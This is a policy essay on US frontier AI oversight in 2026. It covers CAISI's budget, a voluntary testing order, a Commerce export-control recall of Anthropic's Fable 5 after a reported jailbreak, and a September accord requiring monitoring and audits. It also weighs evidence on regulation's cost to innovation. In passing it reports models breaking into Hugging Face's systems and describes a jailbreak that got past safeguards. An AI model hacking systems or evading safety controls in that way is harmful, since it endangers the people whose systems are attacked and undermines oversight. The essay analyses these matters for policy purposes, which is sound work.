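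Outside testers may also never see a model that a company uses only internally, though it can still do harm. For example, OpenAI had not yet released one of the models that broke into Hugging Face. The June order partly addresses this by letting developers approach officials about models still in development. However, the access it describes is tied to a planned release, so a developer that intends to keep a model in-house has no obvious point at which to submit it.

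### The case for secrecy and consent

Customers can't use unpublished results to choose a model, other developers can't learn from them about flaws their own models may share, and legislators can't use them either. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes strengthening the order to address these problems, because the public should not have to accept AI's outputs on "institutional faith".

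Defenders of secrecy have a strong argument when the tests concern weapons. Testing realistically whether a model can help someone make a nerve agent requires people who know how nerve agents are made, and many of them are bound by classification rules. Publishing the questions would give attackers information and let developers train their models to pass. Companies may also be more candid if they know that an unfinished model's failures won't be reported in the press or used in a lawsuit, and OpenAI's experience in California suggests that it is reasonable for them to fear this.

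But this mostly justifies keeping methods secret, and Britain has done that while still publishing selected results. Without teaching anyone to make a weapon, CAISI could at least publish which models it tested, how long it had them, whether it found a serious flaw and whether the developer fixed it.

The argument for voluntary testing is partly legal. In *Kicking the Tires*, Ball and Frazier (2026) argued that the administration lacked the authority to make frontier developers submit to vetting, but could arrange voluntary vetting with existing tools at CAISI and CISA. If they were right, the choice in May 2026 was between voluntary tests and waiting for Congress.

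Voluntary testing also makes it easier for testers to get help from a company's engineers, who can explain how a safeguard works, supply special versions of the model and answer questions quickly. The fixes at OpenAI and Anthropic came out of this kind of cooperation. A law can order a company to hand over a model, but it's harder to order its engineers to be helpful, and a company that expects punishment may have lawyers deal with the testers instead. Voluntary testing doesn't help with a company that refuses to cooperate, and testers need enough staff to use the help they get.

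### Money and staff

Reports put CAISI's budget at either $10 million or about $15 million, depending on whether they count a loan. Congress appropriated $10 million for fiscal year 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. IFP's figure of about $15 million adds half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, which was spread over 2025 and 2026. Fiscal year 2026 ended on 30 September, so the lower figure is the better guide to what CAISI can count on. The Associated Press used the lower figure in November, in a story that ABC News carried as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

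| Source of the figure | Dollars per year for CAISI |
|---|---|
| Appropriation, fiscal 2024 to 2026 | 10 million |
| Appropriation plus loan, fiscal 2026 | About 15 million |
| House bill to put CAISI into law | 20 million |
| IFP's estimate for a minimal centre | 26 million |
| President's request for fiscal 2027 | 27 million |
| IFP's estimate for all its assigned tasks | 84 million |
| Estimate by the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte | Close to 100 million |

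IFP puts the full cost of a technical specialist at around $350,000 a year. At that price, $10 million would pay for 28 people and leave almost nothing for computing or outside contractors. The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told Congress in July that the experts CAISI needs could easily earn more at private companies. Obernolte proposed raising the bill's figure to $100 million but withdrew the amendment, saying nobody could yet know exactly what the centre would need.

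Britain's AI Security Institute reports £66 million in funding a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing resources. The Associated Press puts CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of the British institute's. IFP calculates that CAISI would have $850 million a year if the United States spent the same share of its government budget as Britain does. That comparison exaggerates the need, because testing a model doesn't cost more in a larger country. The $84 million estimate is more useful and is close to what Britain already spends.

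CAISI also has problems that more money would not solve. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST, CAISI's parent institute, has been filling in. By August members of Congress were asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports. It also has a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

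Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Some people think this could bring the centre more influence and money. Critics worry that officials could alter or tone down the centre's findings to suit the industry. With no published reports, outsiders would have no way to tell.

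## How government pressure changes a voluntary scheme

A developer can lawfully ignore every invitation in the June 2026 order and release its model, but whether it risks doing so depends on what else the government could do to it. Federal officials decide which technologies companies may export, which AI products their agencies buy and which suppliers they treat as security risks. They can use these powers against a company that has broken no testing rule.

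Suppose that waiting two weeks to release a model would cost a developer $50 million, and that an order pulling the model from the market would cost it $1 billion. The developer is better off waiting if it thinks refusing would raise the chance of such an order by more than five percentage points. Officials don't have to make a threat, or even decide what they would do, as long as the developer is unsure. Even one real sanction can add a lot of pressure, because every other developer that sees it will raise its estimate of the risk.

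Companies have reasons besides fear to go along. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* argues that the leading companies gain from a scheme run at officials' discretion because, unlike smaller competitors, they help to write its rules and can become, or choose, the "trusted partners" that get early access.

### Nineteen days without Fable

In the White House text of the June order, the clause that disclaims licensing begins "Nothing in this section", so it limits only the section that sets up the testing framework. A later clause preserves all of agencies' existing legal powers. Under another, the order creates no right enforceable against the government, so a company could not have sued to enforce the disclaimer.

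Ten days after Trump signed the order, the administration used one of those other powers. Anthropic had recently released Fable 5, a public version of its Mythos 5 model with extra safeguards against hacking. Officials had tried and failed to persuade the company to hold back the new models, according to an Axios report quoted in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. Amazon then told the government about a jailbreak.

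At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from both models, including those inside the United States and those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic shut both models down for everyone instead of trying to sort its customers by nationality, as Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* notes. In Transformer's view, officials knew Anthropic would have to shut the models down for everyone, and wanted them off the market for Americans too.

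The department used an "is-informed letter", a private notice telling one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Just Security reports that officials have sent such letters fairly regularly to stop American firms from supplying chips and chip-making equipment to China. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), Commerce gave two legal grounds this time:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security.
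- Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations allows the department to tell a company that specific exports or transfers need a licence.

Greenberg Traurig calls this the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model. The legal difficulty is that Anthropic had not shipped anything. A Harvard Law Review blog essay discusses whether a company "exports" something when a person abroad sends its model a prompt and gets a reply. If so, Commerce can in effect withdraw almost any American model, since nearly all have foreign users. The department lifted the controls before anyone had settled the question.

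Anthropic complied and objected on the same day. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had described the jailbreak only verbally. As Anthropic understood it, the jailbreak consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. This had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak. Before the launch, the American government, the British institute and private testers had helped attack Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to justify recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people, no frontier developer could release a new model.

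That is the company's account, and it has a strong interest in making the jailbreak sound trivial. The administration's side is harder to assess because officials published so little. One told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. This is a sensible reason for delay, because if a model finds software flaws faster than defenders can repair them, a few weeks' head start could be valuable, however minor the jailbreak. But it applies equally to any model this good at hacking, and it doesn't explain why officials let Fable launch and then withdrew it.

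On 26 June Commerce allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a few approved organisations, according to Stratfor. The department revoked its letter soon afterwards. Everhem's *The Anatomy of Algorithmic Export Control Revocation* gives 1 July as the date both models returned worldwide.

### OpenAI waits

OpenAI announced its GPT-5.6 models on the same day that Commerce eased the controls on Mythos. It offered them only to a small group of partners and identified those partners to the government. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, called this "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned an open launch but changed the plan at the government's request. The company also said it did not want such a process to become "the long-term default".

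According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. The White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved the release. Altman told CNBC that it had been "a very productive process". Axios wrote that, after what happened to Fable, AI companies "need to keep the government happy".

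The White House's denial may be literally true, since OpenAI never needed a permit. But before the export controls, Anthropic turned down a request to hold back its models, and two weeks after them, OpenAI accepted a similar one. This is what one would expect if the controls had made refusal look much more dangerous. Two cases can't prove that, and OpenAI might have agreed anyway, because it was on better terms with the administration and may have shared the officials' worries about the model.

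The administration and Anthropic had been fighting since February, when the Defense Department began trying to label the company a "supply chain risk" after a dispute over military use of its models. The restriction on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 is good evidence that officials had a policy for the whole industry and weren't simply punishing Anthropic, and Lee (2026) drew that conclusion in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*. The restriction doesn't show that the policy was even-handed, because OpenAI had to postpone part of a launch while Anthropic lost two working products in an evening.

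### The argument over "de facto licensing"

People who disagree about most of AI policy described these events in similar terms. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank, called the result a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". Its main objection was that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get a licence. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) called it "a licensing system in disguise", and pointed out that the White House had never raised export controls as a possible tool, so no company could have planned for them. The left-leaning Center for American Progress considers the scheme voluntary "in name only".

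But they want different remedies. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It objects to a president making such decisions alone and in secret. Transformer agrees that truly dangerous models probably need government oversight, but calls this action "the worst version" of such oversight because officials acted after the launch and without agreed thresholds. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases under a statute with a clear and fair process.

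Asad Ramzanali, a technology official under Biden, told Axios that "given where things are", the administration's attempt to set rules for powerful models was right for both the companies and the government, although the country should never have reached that point. An official who learns of a serious danger in a model already on sale can't wait for Congress to pass a law. That urgency justifies a quick, temporary restriction, and nineteen days was fairly quick, but it doesn't justify keeping the reasons from the company that had to obey.

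What happened in June was not quite licensing, because Anthropic launched Fable 5 without needing permission. But the government showed that it could recall a model, and fear of a recall then had the effect of a licensing rule when OpenAI launched GPT-5.6. In some ways this is worse for developers than real licensing, because they have to guess whether they need to wait. It is also worse for customers, since businesses that had built Fable 5 into their own software lost it overnight, whereas a model that officials hold back before release has no users to disrupt.

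### What a published rule would have changed

The administration has not published the testing framework that companies agreed to in August, though doing so could have ended much of the guessing. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework applies to models that are "state-of-the-art" and pose a national security risk, but a person familiar with the briefing said that officials had not clearly defined either term. Officials want companies to submit models that are nearly ready to launch. Several officials, not a single agency, will run the reviews. A developer's own staff may also have limited access to the model during the review, which would be an unusual restraint on in-house use.

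In a letter of 9 September from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), 28 organisations asked Trump to publish the framework. The signatories ranged from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the consumer group Public Citizen. They accepted that officials might have to withhold parts of the framework, but not the standards or how the process works. They also warned that sharing the rulebook only with the largest companies could entrench those companies.

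Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute had made a simpler objection in August. He argued that officials test models to reassure people about the models' safety, which secret tests with secret results can't do. In *Cato’s Londoño* (2026), he also asked whether a developer that made a false safety claim but passed the government's review could be held liable for the damage, a question nobody outside the process can answer.

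Published criteria would probably have made the most difference in June. If the rule had treated a jailbreak as serious only when it gave attackers abilities they couldn't get from other public models, Fable would, on Anthropic's account, have stayed on sale. If the rule had instead barred public release of any model with Mythos's hacking ability until the government had hardened its systems, Fable would not have launched when it did. The second rule is stricter than what happened, but under either one Anthropic and its customers would have known in advance what was allowed.

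Deadlines would have helped less. GPT-5.6 was in limited release for about two weeks and Fable was offline for less than three, while the June order allows up to 30 days for government access alone. A formal limit might even have become the usual waiting time. It would be most useful at the next stage, when trusted partners have the model, because the order sets no limit there and, as Just Security points out, a model could stay at that stage indefinitely.

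A right of appeal would rarely bring a model back sooner, because few courts could decide such a case in nineteen days. It could still improve the original decision, since officials who expect to defend an order before a judge have a reason to collect written evidence first. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to require disclosure and court review whenever an administration restricts a model, whichever legal power it uses.

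Equal treatment is the hardest thing to check under the present system. An outsider can't tell whether the same jailbreak in a competitor's model would have brought the same letter. The Center for American Progress imagines a president who gives the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election and refuses it to the Democrats. There is no sign that this has happened, but it would be hard to detect without public criteria for trusted partners. One of the fellows' proposals in FAS's *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* would have independent, federally funded research centres assess the government's testing standards. The centres could do this without making the tests public.

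Even under a perfect testing rule, Commerce could send another letter to a company that had passed every test, and only Congress or the courts could change that.

### The September accord

The agreement that six companies signed with Trump on 29 September is at least public. Trump posted it online, and it takes up two pages, one of them for signatures, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes. The White House calls it the Accord on Super Intelligence, using the administration's new name for AI. The document itself is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", and it asks each company for four layers of control:

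1. Internal controls monitor what models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and should also prevent models from hacking into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of whether the controls work.
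4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

This goes further than the June order in one respect, because it applies during training and so covers models that a company doesn't plan to release.

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the White House published deadlines it had agreed with the companies. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. The last column below is a judgement of what an outsider could confirm.

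| Deadline | Each company's promise | What an outsider could confirm |
|---|---|---|
| **31 December 2026** | Form an internal team to monitor safety | Only what the company chooses to describe |
| **31 December 2026** | Hire an outside auditor | Whether it has done so, if it names the auditor |
| **31 December 2026** | Announce a plan and timetable for technical controls | Whether the plan exists and how specific it is |
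| **31 January 2027** | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Very little, unless it publishes them |
| **31 January 2027** | Aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance | Very little, and the promise is only to try |

Each company picks its own auditor to assess whether its controls "are operating as intended" (quoted in the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, 2026). The company decides what the controls are intended to do, so a weak control that works as designed would pass. The auditor reports to the board committee, and the companies have set no deadline for finishing the audits.

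Nobody has announced a penalty for breaking the accord. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no mechanism for enforcing the commitments that Trump called "morally binding". A company that falsely claimed to have hired an auditor might break laws against deceiving the public, but one that quietly hired a lenient auditor probably would not.

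The administration could also pressure a company as it did in June, though this is much less likely to work for audits. Officials could see at once whether GPT-5.6 was on general sale, but they can't see whether a company's monitoring would catch an agent breaking into another firm's systems. A company has little reason to give in to a threat if nobody would notice that it hadn't complied.

The people involved disagree about how much the accord settles. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, and Basu reports that he treated the matter as settled. Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg both called the accord "a start". According to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the accord's measures into law.

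Writing for Cato, Londoño (2026) called the accord "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, but warned that it left other questions about frontier AI unanswered. This fits Cato's attack on the testing framework, because companies can at least read the accord and decide how to meet it. But Londoño's questions from August apply almost as well to the audits. If the companies don't publish the results, the public won't know what the auditors examined or found.

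Supporters of a statute think the accord does not address the main problem. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that developers make unsafe decisions because they are racing one another and the public bears the consequences. Pascal sees legal liability and regulation as the only remedy. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored a bill called the FRONTIER Act, wants oversight of frontier models placed in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned". A week after the signing, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) set out six principles for legislation and executive action from Senator Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat.

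Duball reports that Trump opposes new federal AI legislation and that Congress is at an impasse. The accord's defenders can therefore answer that the realistic alternative this winter is no federal audit. If the companies meet their deadlines, their auditors will be in place about a year before Illinois's audit requirement begins.

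## What regulation costs developers and innovation

Regulation can end America's lead in AI only if it slows American developers. At a September 2025 hearing, recorded in the Senate Commerce Committee's *AI’ve Got a Plan* (2026), Senator Ted Budd said many people had feared that Biden's order would "suffocate innovation in startups", and Senator Ted Cruz warned of a patchwork of state rules that often conflict. Neither senator quantified the harm in his opening statement.

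Rules could slow developers in four ways. Compliance takes money and staff. Much of that cost is the same for a small firm as for a large one, so it could keep new competitors out. Companies and investors may hold back if they can't tell what several governments want. And the documents a company publishes could give away its secrets. The evidence is much better for some of these effects than for others.

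### The direct cost of compliance

The most detailed estimate comes from *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) by The Future Society, a non-profit that wanted stricter rules. It covers the toughest version of the AI Act then under negotiation. It assumes that a developer would assign five extra people to evaluate each model for at least three months, pay for outside tests (including a second round after failing the first), and spend €360,000 on documentation and quality management. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, these items add up to about €1.4 million, or 0.07% of the €2 billion that the developer would invest in the model.

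That percentage understates the relative cost of the rules because the €2 billion includes the full price of chips that the company could later use for other models. The €1.4 million is nearly 3% of staff and energy costs alone, which are about €50 million. The €1.4 million figure is also a "back-of-the-envelope" estimate for a draft that differs from the final Act.

In *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, Rinehart (2025) of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, asked leading language models to read the RAISE Act and estimate how many hours a frontier developer would need to comply. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 in each later year. They were based on a June 2025 draft that still required audits and barred developers from releasing unreasonably risky models, so complying with the final Act should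 take less work. Even at $1,000 an hour, a high rate for a lawyer, 2,810 hours would cost only about $2.8 million.

Official figures may be no better. The Commerce Department estimated that a reporting rule it proposed under Biden's order would take 5,000 hours a year across as many as 15 companies, or 333 hours each. Three industry groups called this far too low. In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, Rinehart (2025) asked three chatbots the same question. Their first-year estimates were 1,140 hours from Claude, 380 from Grok and 280 from ChatGPT. Rinehart concluded that officials may systematically underestimate such costs, but on this rule only Claude's estimate gives that conclusion much support. Rinehart also cites a 2018 review by Congress's auditors, who found that some official paperwork estimates were far too high and others far too low.

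The best-known study of SB 1047, the bill that Newsom vetoed, contains no estimate of compliance costs. Encina Advisors' *Economic Impacts of 2024 Bills* (2024) predicted that "substantial portions" of California's AI industries would close or leave the state, but Encina admitted that the loss was difficult to quantify. The California Chamber of Commerce, which led a coalition against the bill, publicised the study in CalChamber Alert's *AI Models Bill Will Hurt Economy, State Industry Leadership, Study Concludes* (2024). The study's figures, such as the $27.4 billion that AI start-ups in the San Francisco Bay Area raised in 2023, show how much California had to lose, but not how much of it the bill would have driven away. The study also misreports a 132% rise in capital gains tax revenue, from $7.6 billion to $17.6 billion, as a 32% increase.

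SB 1047 would have been much more burdensome than the laws that followed it. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, developers would have needed the bill's "kill switch" in place before training a model, and could have faced a penalty of up to 10% of the model's computing cost for a first violation. So even if Encina was right about SB 1047, its prediction would not apply to SB 53.

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of what SB 53 costs developers. Most of the companies it covers were already writing safety frameworks and system cards, so the extra cost is probably below the European figure.

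None of these estimates includes the cost of delay, which matters most to the competitiveness argument. If a two-week wait costs a developer $50 million, as in the earlier example, that is more than thirty times The Future Society's estimate of total compliance costs. California's and New York's laws add no waiting period, but they can still take up the time of safety researchers, who are scarce, and spending more does not quickly increase their number.

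### Fixed costs and small firms

The Future Society's estimate of €1.4 million is about $1.5 million. That is 0.075% of annual revenue for the imaginary company with revenue of $2 billion. For a firm with revenue of $20 million, the same cost is 7.5% of annual revenue, which could be its entire profit.

A small firm would pay somewhat less to comply if it trained a smaller model, but the cost would not fall in proportion to the computing power. The Future Society estimated compliance at about €0.8 million for a model trained with 10^24 operations, which is more than half the cost for a model trained with 100 times as much computing power. This is why opponents say that regulation protects the largest companies.

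The revenue and compute thresholds in the American laws change the result almost completely:

| Developer | Share of revenue if every developer had full duties | Under California's thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| **$2 billion revenue, model above 10^26** | 0.075% | 0.075% |
| **Just over $500 million, model above 10^26** | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| **$20 million, model above 10^26** | 7.5% | Basic facts at release and incident reports only |
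| **$20 million, model below 10^26** | 7.5% | Nothing |

If compliance costs $1.5 million, as estimated, no company with full duties pays more than 0.3% of its revenue. If the estimate is ten times too low, the maximum would be 3%. An earlier version of SB 53 set the revenue threshold at $100 million, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). At that threshold, $1.5 million would have been 1.5% of revenue.

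Most AI start-ups don't train frontier models. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the RAISE Act doesn't cover companies that only use, host or build on other developers' models. Europe's safety duties have no revenue threshold, so a start-up with $20 million in revenue would have to meet them in full if it trained a model using more than 10^25 operations. But The Future Society estimated the investment in such a model at about €234 million. A start-up that has raised that much can afford to comply, even if the cost is high relative to its revenue.

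Rules for large developers can still hurt small ones indirectly. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, whom CalChamber Alert cites, argued that SB 1047's penalties and restrictions on open-source development would harm innovation across the country. Start-ups and universities build on models that large companies give away, and a company that might be held responsible for what others do with its model has a reason to stop giving it away. Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* objected that the original developer would have had to report safety incidents in modified versions of its model. This was a serious objection to SB 1047, but it has much less force against SB 53, which mostly concerns the developer's own documents and conduct.

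Regulatory thresholds give firms just below them a reason not to grow. Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen (2023), in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, studied France, where many labour rules begin when a firm reaches 50 employees. They matched company records to patents and found that the share of firms that innovate drops sharply just below the threshold. When demand rose, firms just under 50 employees also increased their patenting less than other firms did. In their model, the rules act like a tax of about 2.5% on profit and cut innovation across the economy by 5% to 6%. Almost all of the loss is in minor improvements rather than radical inventions.

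This study is well designed, but a developer approaching $500 million in revenue is in a very different position from a French firm with 49 employees. The developer would have to give up growth worth many millions of dollars to avoid a cost of about $1.5 million. The compute threshold is easier to avoid, since a company chooses in advance how much computing power to use. If the company stays under it by finding a more efficient way to train an equally good model, the law may fail to cover a model it was meant to regulate, but it has hardly slowed innovation.

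### Privacy law and drug approval

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in May 2018, provides the best evidence that a digital rule can stop new products from appearing. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from July 2016 to October 2019. When the law took effect, over a third of the available apps left the store, and the rate of new app arrivals fell by 47.2%.

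In their explanation, developers launch an app only if they expect its revenue to exceed its cost. The GDPR raised costs and also reduced revenue, because developers now needed users' consent to process the data behind targeted advertising, so fewer apps were worth launching. Developers can't tell in advance which apps will succeed, so the lost apps included potential successes as well as weak ones. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations within about a year fell nearly as much as the total number of new apps. The model implies that, in the long run, users lose 32% of the benefit they get from apps beyond what they pay for them, not counting the value of the extra privacy.

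Janßen and colleagues also surveyed 650 German app developers. One in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The survey makes it more plausible that the law caused the decline. The store data alone can't quite show this. The GDPR covers any app that handles Europeans' personal data, wherever its developer is based, so the economists had no good group of unaffected apps for comparison, and a change in Google's own policies at the same time could produce a similar decline.

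*The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, by Jia, Jin and Wagman, compared venture capital deals in the EU with deals in the United States and elsewhere between January 2014 and April 2019. After the law took effect, the EU had 26.1% fewer deals a month relative to the United States, according to the publisher's summary, INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021). The fall was 30.3% for companies up to three years old and 34% for early-stage deals.

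These numbers may exaggerate the damage. If an investor moved money from a European deal to an American one, the comparison counts the move twice. The effect was also largest in the first six months, and the data stop before the law's first anniversary. A follow-up, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025), suggests that investors did adjust. It found that American investors made fewer deals in the EU but partly made up for this by joining deals that European investors led.

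Little of what the GDPR studies found carries over to disclosure duties on a few very large developers. The GDPR applied to huge numbers of small firms and restricted a main source of their income. An app that might earn €5,000 isn't worth launching if compliance costs €10,000, but a company about to spend $2 billion on a model won't cancel it over $1.5 million in compliance costs. The studies are a much better guide to what would happen if a legislature extended these duties to every company that trains or adapts a model.

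Drug approval is the classic case of regulation that keeps products off the market until the government approves them. Since 1962, American drug companies have had to prove that a new drug works, not only that it is safe. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, Sam Peltzman (1973) used earlier data to predict how many new drugs would have appeared without that law. The actual number fell from more than 40 a year to about 16, and Peltzman attributed the whole drop to the law. By his account, patients lost more from missing useful drugs than they gained from avoiding useless ones.

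Critics replied that the number of new drugs had begun to fall before 1962. *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, 1978) tested this by comparing the United States with Britain, which had looser rules. During the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. Much of the decline would therefore probably have happened without the 1962 law, but the law still seems to have roughly doubled the cost of developing a new drug.

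That is a strong warning about licensing AI models but a weak one about making developers publish documents. Winter and Bullock (2026) make a similar distinction in *Radical Optionality*. They think overregulation of nuclear power has probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths, because people kept breathing polluted air from other fuels. Yet they want governments to learn much more about AI and build the expertise to regulate it, and they call the burden of such measures on AI companies negligible.

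### Secrets

A developer that spends heavily on a new technique expects to profit from it before others catch up. A law that makes it reveal the technique reduces that profit, and with it the incentive to invest. Other developers gain from the disclosure, however, so innovation as a whole could rise or fall. Chinese competitors can also read what an American company publishes on its website, and people who make the competitiveness argument consider their gain a loss for the United States.

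*Reporting Regulation and Corporate Innovation* (Breuer, Leuz and Vanhaverbeke, 2019) found that making firms publish their financial accounts discouraged innovation. The evidence came from size thresholds in European accounting rules and a German crackdown on firms that had not published their accounts. Other firms learned from the published accounts, but not enough to offset the lost innovation, and innovation became more concentrated in a few large companies.

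This study is the closest of the group to AI disclosure, because the rules required only information. But small firms with one good product seem to have suffered most, and American frontier laws mostly don't cover such firms. Financial accounts also show competitors where profits are being made. A safety framework describes the dangers a company tests for and how it would respond to them, which is much less useful to someone trying to build a better model.

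California's legislators let developers redact trade secrets and also kept some of the most sensitive material out of public view. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required developers to publish risk assessments of models they use only internally. The final law requires only confidential summaries of those assessments, which the Office of Emergency Services may show only to staff with a specific need to know. Europe requires more disclosure, including a public summary of the content a developer used for training.

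Companies can fairly respond that the security of a confidential file depends on the agency that keeps it, and that a state disaster agency is not an obvious place to store descriptions of unreleased models. Still, nobody seems to have documented a competitor copying something valuable from a document that an AI safety law required. Companies may be reluctant to report such a case, but they would also have good reason to tell legislators about it.

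### Can regulation help innovation?

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that good rules often speed up innovation. Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde proposed a similar idea in 1995, which economists call the Porter hypothesis. They suggested that well-designed environmental rules push firms to find improvements that can repay the cost of complying, and sometimes more.

A 2017 review by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato found that environmental rules lead companies to invent cleaner technology and generally do little harm to their competitiveness. But the benefits of those inventions did not appear to cover the companies' costs, so the evidence gives little support to the claim that regulation pays for itself. Abiri credits environmental standards with creating the electric car makers Tesla and BYD, but leaves out the large subsidies both companies received.

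Regulation could also help developers by making customers trust them. A hospital can't easily tell whether a model is secure, and may be more willing to buy one if the law punishes developers for lying about its security. This is plausible for business customers, who already seem to get more information from developers than consumers do. Abiri adds that companies report smoother development under good governance frameworks, though this relies on companies' accounts of their own work. Abiri also says that investment flows towards regulated markets, which is hard to reconcile with what Jia, Jin and Wagman found in Europe.

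Opponents of regulation most often cite Europe's weakness in technology. In *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024), law professor Anu Bradford blames that weakness on a market still divided along national lines, a shortage of investment capital, harsh bankruptcy laws that discourage risk, and a failure to attract talented immigrants, rather than on regulation. The timing supports her view, since Google, Amazon and Facebook dominated their markets years before the GDPR.

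Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, put more of the blame on regulation in a 2024 report for the European Commission. He counted about 100 EU laws focused on technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks, and urged the EU to "profoundly refocus its collective efforts on closing the innovation gap" (quoted in Winter and Bullock). But he also complained about divided markets and scarce capital, so the two disagree mostly about emphasis.

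A rough calculation supports Bradford. According to Draghi's report, funds in the EU raised 5% of the world's venture capital, compared with 52% in the United States. If the GDPR permanently cut European investment by 26.1%, reversing the whole effect would raise Europe's share from 5% to a little under 7%, a worthwhile gain that would still leave nearly all of the gap.

The AI Act has had even less time to have an effect. Its duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, when Europe was already well behind. Investors could have reacted earlier, while the law was under negotiation, although Jia, Jin and Wagman found that most of the GDPR's effect came after it began to apply rather than when the EU adopted it.

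The EU has nevertheless begun to retreat. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's rules for high-risk applications, such as software that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. Its measures also include simpler registration and more flexible monitoring after sale. These changes show that European politicians came to believe the rules were too heavy, but they aren't evidence that the rules had slowed anyone down. The changes also mainly help companies that sell applications. Germany's statistical office estimated in 2024 that one high-risk system would cost roughly $600,000 to bring into compliance and another $100,000 a year, according to *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*. The first-year cost would be about 3% of revenue for a firm with $20 million in revenue, so that firm has a much better case for relief than a frontier developer.

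### Overlapping laws and preemption

Uncertainty can cost more than compliance, because a company that doesn't know what the law requires may drop a project altogether. INFORMS lists this uncertainty among the likely reasons for the fall in European investment, since member states could enforce the GDPR differently. Encina Advisors made a similar complaint about SB 1047, which applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. It quoted the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which had asked whether that sum included researchers' salaries, earlier training runs or the cost of a model that someone else had built.

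State legislators have introduced hundreds of AI bills in the past few years, but differences between state laws don't always create conflicts. For example, New York's deadline for incident reports is shorter than California's, so a developer can meet both by reporting to each state by New York's deadline. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* nevertheless treats the shorter deadline as evidence of another unique state standard. Laws conflict when one state requires what another forbids, and the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois don't seem to do that.

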